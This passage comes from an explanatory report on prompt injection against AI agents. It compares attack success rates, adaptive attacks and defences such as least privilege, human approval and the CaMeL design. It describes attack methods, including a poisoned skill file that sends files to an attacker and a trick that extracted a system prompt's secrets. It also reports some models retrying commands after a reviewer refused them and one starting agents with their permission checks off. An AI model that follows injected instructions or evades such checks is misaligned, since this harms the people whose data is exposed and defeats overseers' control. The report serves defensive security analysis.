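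The figures are also old for a fast-moving subject. Verizon's data ends in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December, both before the Cline attack. *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), Verizon's press release for the report, acknowledges that the data predates the latest advances in AI models. Injection may have become more common since then, and the 2027 reports could show it. The scans of public web pages in early 2026 found plenty of attempts but no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, so there was no sign of a sudden change just after the data ends.

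In 2025, most companies may have had little for an injection to exploit. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, but this counted anyone who used it at least once every 15 days, including people who only typed questions into a chatbot. The most important number here is how many companies had an agent that read outsiders' text and could act on it, and none of the three reports gives it.

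Low adoption alone could explain a low count of prompt injection breaches, but not a complete absence. Suppose one company in 20 had such an agent, and injection caused 31% of the breaches at those companies, the same share that software flaws caused across Verizon's whole sample. If those companies suffered breaches at the same rate as everyone else, injection would account for about 1.5% of all breaches. A table could include so small a share under "everything else", even though the danger to the companies with agents would be severe. But that share would still be about 300 of Verizon's 19,905 breaches, and someone would probably have remarked on them. For the count to be zero, investigators must also have missed or mislabelled the cases, or attackers must seldom have succeeded.

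The same calculation also shows the danger of judging one company's risk from the averages. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, points out that its percentages describe organisations whose breaches were detected and reported, not the chance that a given company will be attacked in a given way. He suggests treating them as a baseline and adjusting for the company's own defences and history. For Tarn, the baseline is a good reason to patch its servers and train its help desk before worrying about hidden text in quotations. It is a much poorer guide for a company that lets an agent run commands while reading messages from strangers, because perhaps few of the companies behind the 2025 figures were doing that.

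## Whether a more resistant model or tighter permissions stops the attack

Experimenters can separate the effect of a model from that of its permissions by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Some have tried the same attacks on many models, and others have kept the model and restricted what it could do. Breach figures don't allow this comparison, because investigators see only the combination the victim was running.

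### How often current models give in

AI companies report injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead gives the share of attempts that the model withstood. That share rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in tests with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that plants instructions for an agent to find. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so these results may overstate the models' resistance to other attacks.

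Gray Swan, an outside security firm that runs contests in hijacking AI agents, has collected attacks from those contests. Developers test their models against these attacks and report the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. The Decoder gives figures for the slightly older Claude Opus 5.

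Google is harder to assess. According to VentureBeat, its Gemini 3 card discusses injection under mitigations but gives no rate. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that Google runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without each defence, but gives no results either.

The newest outside comparison, *FrontierBreach*, also covers Google's models. It comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI risk management. *FrontierBreach* hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacker's aims include stealing data and encrypting files for ransom. The comparison ran all 22 models at medium effort.

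*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks through a different entry point, the instruction files called "skills" that users download to teach an agent a new job. One skill for making presentations contained an extra line telling the agent to back up every edited file to a server, which belonged to the attacker. The paper used 202 pairings of an injection with a task, and the agents tested included Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

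| Test | How it counts success | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, run by OpenAI | Each query separately | GPT-6 Astra 0.21%, down from 3.77% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, run for OpenAI | At least one success in 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra 8.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, reported by The Decoder | After 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Opus 4.8 5.5% |
| Anthropic's browser test, reported by The Decoder | 129 scenarios in Anthropic's own software | Claude Opus 5 0% |
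| Office tasks, from PromptArmor | Marked "k=5", which usually means five tries at each case | Gemini 4 Carbon 2.4%, GPT-6 Astra 7.6%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 10.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 33.3%, Grok 4.5 91.4% |
| Skill files, from Schmotz and colleagues | Varies with the type of injection | Up to 80% for the frontier models of early 2026 |

The three results for Opus 5 are attack success rates of 0%, 2.0% and 10.0%. The browser test ran the model with Anthropic's own protections in place. PromptArmor advertises the highest success rates of any benchmark on leading models, so it has an incentive to choose attacks that work. A company deciding whether to let Opus 5 read its mail can't treat any of the three rates as its actual risk.

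Even the ranking of the models differs between tests. Opus 5 has a lower attack success rate than GPT-6 Astra on Gray Swan's attacks, though the two companies may not have used the same set. Astra does better on PromptArmor's test, but the gap is smaller than each result's margin of error, which is about four points.

Comparisons within one test are more reliable, and they show very large differences between models. Swapping Grok 4.5 for Gemini 4 Carbon would have cut successful attacks on PromptArmor's office tasks by about 97%. A difference that large is hard to reconcile with the idea that the injection is only a way to deliver an attack on a software flaw. The differences also matter to a company choosing a supplier, because a newer model is not always safer. PromptArmor's attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 31.4% of the time against its Kimi K3.

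### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes static attacks, which the tester prepares in advance, from iterative-adaptive attacks, in which the attacker watches what the agent does and tries again with a better attack. Static attacks take little effort to run, are repeatable, and let a tester give every model the same test. But a developer may already have trained its model on those attacks or similar ones, whereas an adaptive attacker keeps looking for weaknesses the developer missed.

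The success rate of attacks on the same model varies widely with the method used. Franco (2026) tried jailbreaks on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, while adaptive ones succeeded between 2.72% and 8.19% of the time. In Cisco's tests of GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from 2.74% for attacks in a single message to 24.68% for attacks spread over a conversation. For Gemini 3 Pro, it rose from 18.10% to 73.35%.

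The attacker's skill matters too. In a copy of one of Gray Swan's contests, OpenAI found that GPT-Red could hijack GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

VentureBeat warns against comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's results directly because the companies ran different tests. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known attacks and reported a robustness score of 0.963, which would be an attack success rate of 3.7%. Anthropic ran a much harder test on Opus 4.8, using an attacker that adapted in real time across 129 browser environments, and reported a 31.5% success rate before safeguards were applied. The difference between these rates therefore doesn't show that Claude is more than eight times as easy to hijack.

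It is unclear whether a static or an adaptive test better describes the threat to Tarn. An outsider who emails a quotation with hidden text never sees the clerk's summary, so they can't easily learn from a failure. But they could buy the same assistant, practise on their own mailbox and send Tarn only the version that works. A static test would understate what such a person could do, while an adaptive one might overstate it because Tarn's settings and files would differ from those in the practice copy.

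Two alternatives are meant to avoid the problem. In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) draws on a study of 14 models to propose an adaptive method that isolates one variable at a time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, measures the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model. That cost differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. A price is easier to interpret than a rate because a company can compare it with what its data would be worth to a thief.

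### What happens over many attempts

A low success rate may give little protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per try, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

On the same assumption, GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21% gives the attacker about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and 88% in 1,000. At the earlier rate of 3.77%, the chance in 100 tries would have been 98%. The improvement delays the attacker, who now needs about 330 tries for an even chance of success, up from about 18.

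Published success rates fall well below the formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's figures for very strong attacks on that model. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. VentureBeat reports an even larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, where the success rate rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Independent attempts would have passed 78.6% after about eight.

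The main reason is probably that an average hides differences between tasks. Suppose attacks succeed 9.4% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half. The average is 4.7%, the same as for Opus 4.5. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will have succeeded on nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so the total stays at about 50%. Reusing similar wording also limits what repeated attempts achieve, because a trick that has failed once is likely to fail again.

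An attacker who learns can do better than the formula predicts, though. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that tried to extract three secrets from a system prompt. It made ten attempts in each round and rewrote the most promising. For a long time almost nothing worked. Then the attacker went from extracting fragments of the instructions to extracting most or all of the secrets, typically in a single round. Applying the formula to the success rate from the first 20 rounds would not have predicted this jump.

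In one successful attack, the attacker first asked for a script comparing configurations, with the full prompt stored in a variable, but got only a fragment. The attacker then asked for a script to check whether redaction had worked, explaining that the check needed the real secrets, and got nearly everything.

Human attackers also keep finding new openings. In a three-week contest described by Gray Swan, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The successes continued at a roughly constant rate. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model. Attacks on it succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, about a ninth of the rate for the very strong attacks on the same model.

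Repeated attempts are also harder outside a laboratory. Tarn may block a sender after a few odd quotations, and a hidden paragraph does nothing until the clerk asks a question that retrieves it. Cline's issue-sorting agent was more exposed because it handled every report as it arrived. The formula therefore shows why 99% shouldn't be treated as safe, but it is a poor way to predict when an attack on a particular company will succeed.

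### Why more training attacks can give a weaker defence

Developers lower these success rates mostly by attacking their own model, collecting the injections that work and training the model to resist them. He et al. found a case where more successful attacks did not make better training material.

In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz and colleagues (2026) tested two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small open model Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The worst of the three succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection, and on 11 against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

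Their explanation is that an automated attacker gets a reward for every success, so it tends to repeat what works. If the agent believes a message that says the user's task is already finished, the attacker can send that message in thousands of wordings. Both tools encourage variety but measure it by the wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already noticed that it was meeting the variety requirement by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Training on these attacks may teach the model to resist one trick very thoroughly.

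He et al. compared two trained agents, so their finding doesn't show that training made an agent worse than no training would have. The test was also small, with forty tasks, and they chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the untrained model. But the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. The finding is a good reason to ignore a supplier's boast about how many attacks its model has trained on.

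PIPETTE, a training method, rewards the attacker for successes that existing strategies don't account for. It also trains the agent to ignore the injected text and finish the user's job, because agents often learn to stop work whenever something looks suspicious, which is safe but leaves the job undone. On AgentDojo, a public test of everyday agent tasks, prepared attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could rewrite their text around 250 times still broke up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the 61.86% it completed before training.

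Training can make a model much harder to hijack without making it less useful, but a patient attacker still sometimes succeeds. This fits David C's argument that no complete fix exists but doesn't prove it, since nobody can test every possible attack.

### Changing what the application allows

Deep and colleagues tested different defences on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Rules in the system prompt failed after 49 rounds of attacks, and a screen for suspicious input failed after 39. Marking the user's text as data lasted 84 rounds. Telling the model which instructions had priority lasted 247, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277. A filter written in ordinary code, which blocked any reply containing pieces of the system prompt, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

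The count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers detected leaks by searching each reply for the secret's exact characters, and the filter also blocked replies by matching text. A reply that spelled the secret backwards could have passed the filter and still counted as no leak. The experiment shows that an attacker can't use a prompt to override a rule enforced in code, but it doesn't show that the rule covered every way of revealing the secret.

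The study's conclusion that every defence relying on the model broke also needs a qualification. When the researchers combined all the defences except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted something, but none extracted a whole secret. The combination did much better than any single defence. Swept AI, the company behind the study, sells tools for verifying such systems.

A filter on replies helps only with the second level of reach, where the attacker gets data. A company has four main ways to keep an attack on an agent with tools at a lower level.

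Least privilege means giving the assistant only the data and tools its job needs. If Tarn's assistant can search the purchasing folder but not the sales folder, a hidden paragraph can't make it find next year's price list. If it can draft messages but not send them, the attacker loses most of the third level. Tarn could also change the permissions during a task, for instance by removing the sending tool once the assistant has opened a stranger's email. Google has similar rules, which Gavish calls tool chaining policies, and can change them faster than it can retrain a model.

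Human approval works mainly at the third level. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. A policy telling the agent when to ask the user first reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised transactions fell less, from 6.8% to 4.3%, and its data leaks barely changed, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

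These tests measured agents' own mistakes more than hijacking, and the policy was only text for the model to follow, so an injection might stop the model from asking. Tarn would do better to have the mail software hold every outgoing message until the clerk clicks "send". Even then, the clerk has to notice that the recipient is a stranger, and someone who approves 40 messages a day will not read them all carefully.

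Limits on outgoing connections keep stolen data inside the company, as the list of permitted sites did in the eBay researchers' experiment. They can also stop a fourth-level attack from growing, because a hijacked agent often has to download the attacker's program before running it. These limits don't prevent a false summary, and they fail if a permitted site passes data on, as one did in EchoLeak.

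The last control, isolated code execution, is meant to leave an attacker with nothing to gain from running a program. The program runs in a temporary container that holds no passwords and can't contact other machines, so an attack that reaches the fourth level should not reach the fifth. Coding agents often need to run commands outside the container, which requires another check on whether to allow them. In OpenAI's Codex, a second model reviews these commands.

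Agents sometimes try to get round these checks without an attacker's help. After the reviewer had refused a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to evade the refusal in 5% of OpenAI's tests, usually by repeating something similar. In 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to evade a refusal. Anthropic's monitoring found very rare cases of Mythos 5.1 starting further agents with their permission checks switched off. A restriction is much weaker if the agent can change it, because an attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection can change it too.

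### CaMeL, a design that assumes the model will be fooled

Simple restrictions can't separate a message the clerk wants to send from one the attacker wants to send, because both use the same tool. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposes a way to do this called CaMeL.

Suppose Tarn's clerk writes: "Send Maya the drawing she asked for in her last email, to the address she gives there." A normal agent would read the email and decide what to do next, which is when hidden instructions could take over. CaMeL divides the work:

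1. **A privileged model writes a plan.** It sees the clerk's request and the list of tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short program that finds Maya's last email, extracts the name of the drawing and the address, fetches the drawing and sends it.
2. **Ordinary code runs the plan.** An interpreter calls the tools in the order the program gives. It never shows their results to the privileged model.
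3. **A quarantined model reads the email.** This model has no tools. It can only fill in the two blanks that the program leaves for the drawing's name and the address.
4. **The interpreter labels each value.** The labels record where a value came from and who may see it. CaMeL calls them capabilities, the same word that Hardy used.
5. **A policy checks each action.** Before sending, the interpreter checks whether this recipient may have this document. It then sends the message, refuses, or asks the clerk.

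Because the plan is fixed, an injected email cannot add a step. If the clerk asks only for a summary, the program contains no instruction to send anything. Willison suggested separating a privileged model from a quarantined one in 2023, but that alone does not stop an injected email from changing the details used in the planned steps. A hidden paragraph in Maya's email could make the quarantined model return "price list" as the drawing's name and the attacker's address as Maya's. The program would then follow the plan but send the price list to the attacker. The labels and the policy are meant to catch this.

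CaMeL is therefore an unusually clean test of whether tighter permissions would stop the attack. Even if the model that reads the attacker's text follows it completely, the theft fails as long as the policy is correct.

The revised version of the paper reports that an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. The protected agent also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive. In some of the lost tasks, the user asked the agent to follow instructions in an email or a to-do list. The privileged model can't plan those tasks because it isn't allowed to read the instructions.

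CaMeL doesn't try to stop some attacks. If the clerk asks for a summary and the hidden paragraph gives false bank details, the quarantined model can repeat them and the interpreter will display them, because the plan was to show the clerk a summary. The design limits the attacker to the first level of reach, but Tarn could still pay the wrong account. Somebody also has to write the policies. A policy that is too loose lets data out, while a strict one requires approval so often that the clerk may stop reading the requests.

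A 2026 successor, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applies the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents are harder to protect because they normally need to see each screen before choosing the next click. Foerster and colleagues have the planner write out every step in advance, with branches for the screens that might appear. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test. An attacker can't add new steps, but can sometimes change the screen so that the agent takes the wrong branch.

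### Whether the restrictions remove the point of having an agent

One objection to all these designs is that they make an agent safe by turning it back into ordinary software, when people buy agents because they can read anything, decide what to do and then do it. The results for agents that operate a computer partly support this objection, since a company might not pay for an assistant that can do little more than half of what its competitors' assistants can.

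The objection is much weaker where a permission was never needed. Cline's issue-sorting agent did not need to share a cache with the job that published new releases. The agents in AgentCorruption did not need credentials that could read and delete every other agent in the account. Removing this access would have stopped the attacks even if the models still followed the injected instructions, and users would not have noticed the change. Thacker's advice to repair the application is right for permissions of this kind.

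Tighter permissions help less when the agent needs the dangerous permission to do its job. Schmotz and colleagues point out that designs which fix the agent's actions in advance assume that all legitimate instructions come from a trusted source such as the user. Skills break that assumption, because the user installs a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions. Separating instructions from data doesn't help when the whole file is instructions.

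A filter cannot simply look for malicious instructions, because an instruction to back up every presentation to a server would be sensible if the company owned the server. To test this, Schmotz and colleagues gave agents a company policy that either approved the backup or prohibited sending files to unapproved destinations, so the same instruction was legitimate under one policy and an attack under the other. They conclude that neither larger models nor simple input filters will solve the problem, and that agents need authorisation rules that take account of the task.

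Deep and colleagues suggest a blunter restriction, letting only trusted internal staff use AI systems for sensitive operations until safeguards in code are in place. That would stop a stranger from questioning a chatbot about its secrets. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, which arrived by email, so enterprises would still need to restrict whose text the model reads.

The model's resistance is a large part of what protects a company when it can't remove a permission without making the agent useless, as with a coding agent that has to read strangers' bug reports and run commands. Switching to a model that cuts the share of successful attacks from a third to a few per cent could prevent real break-ins there. The same change would matter less for Tarn's mail assistant, provided that Tarn had already removed the assistant's ability to send data outside the company.

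Companies may also give a more resistant model broader permissions. If Tarn reads that its new model withstands 99.79% of attacks and so lets it send mail without approval, successful injections become rarer but do more damage. If the rate of hijacking fell to a tenth of its previous level while the average loss per hijacking rose twentyfold, Tarn's expected loss would double.
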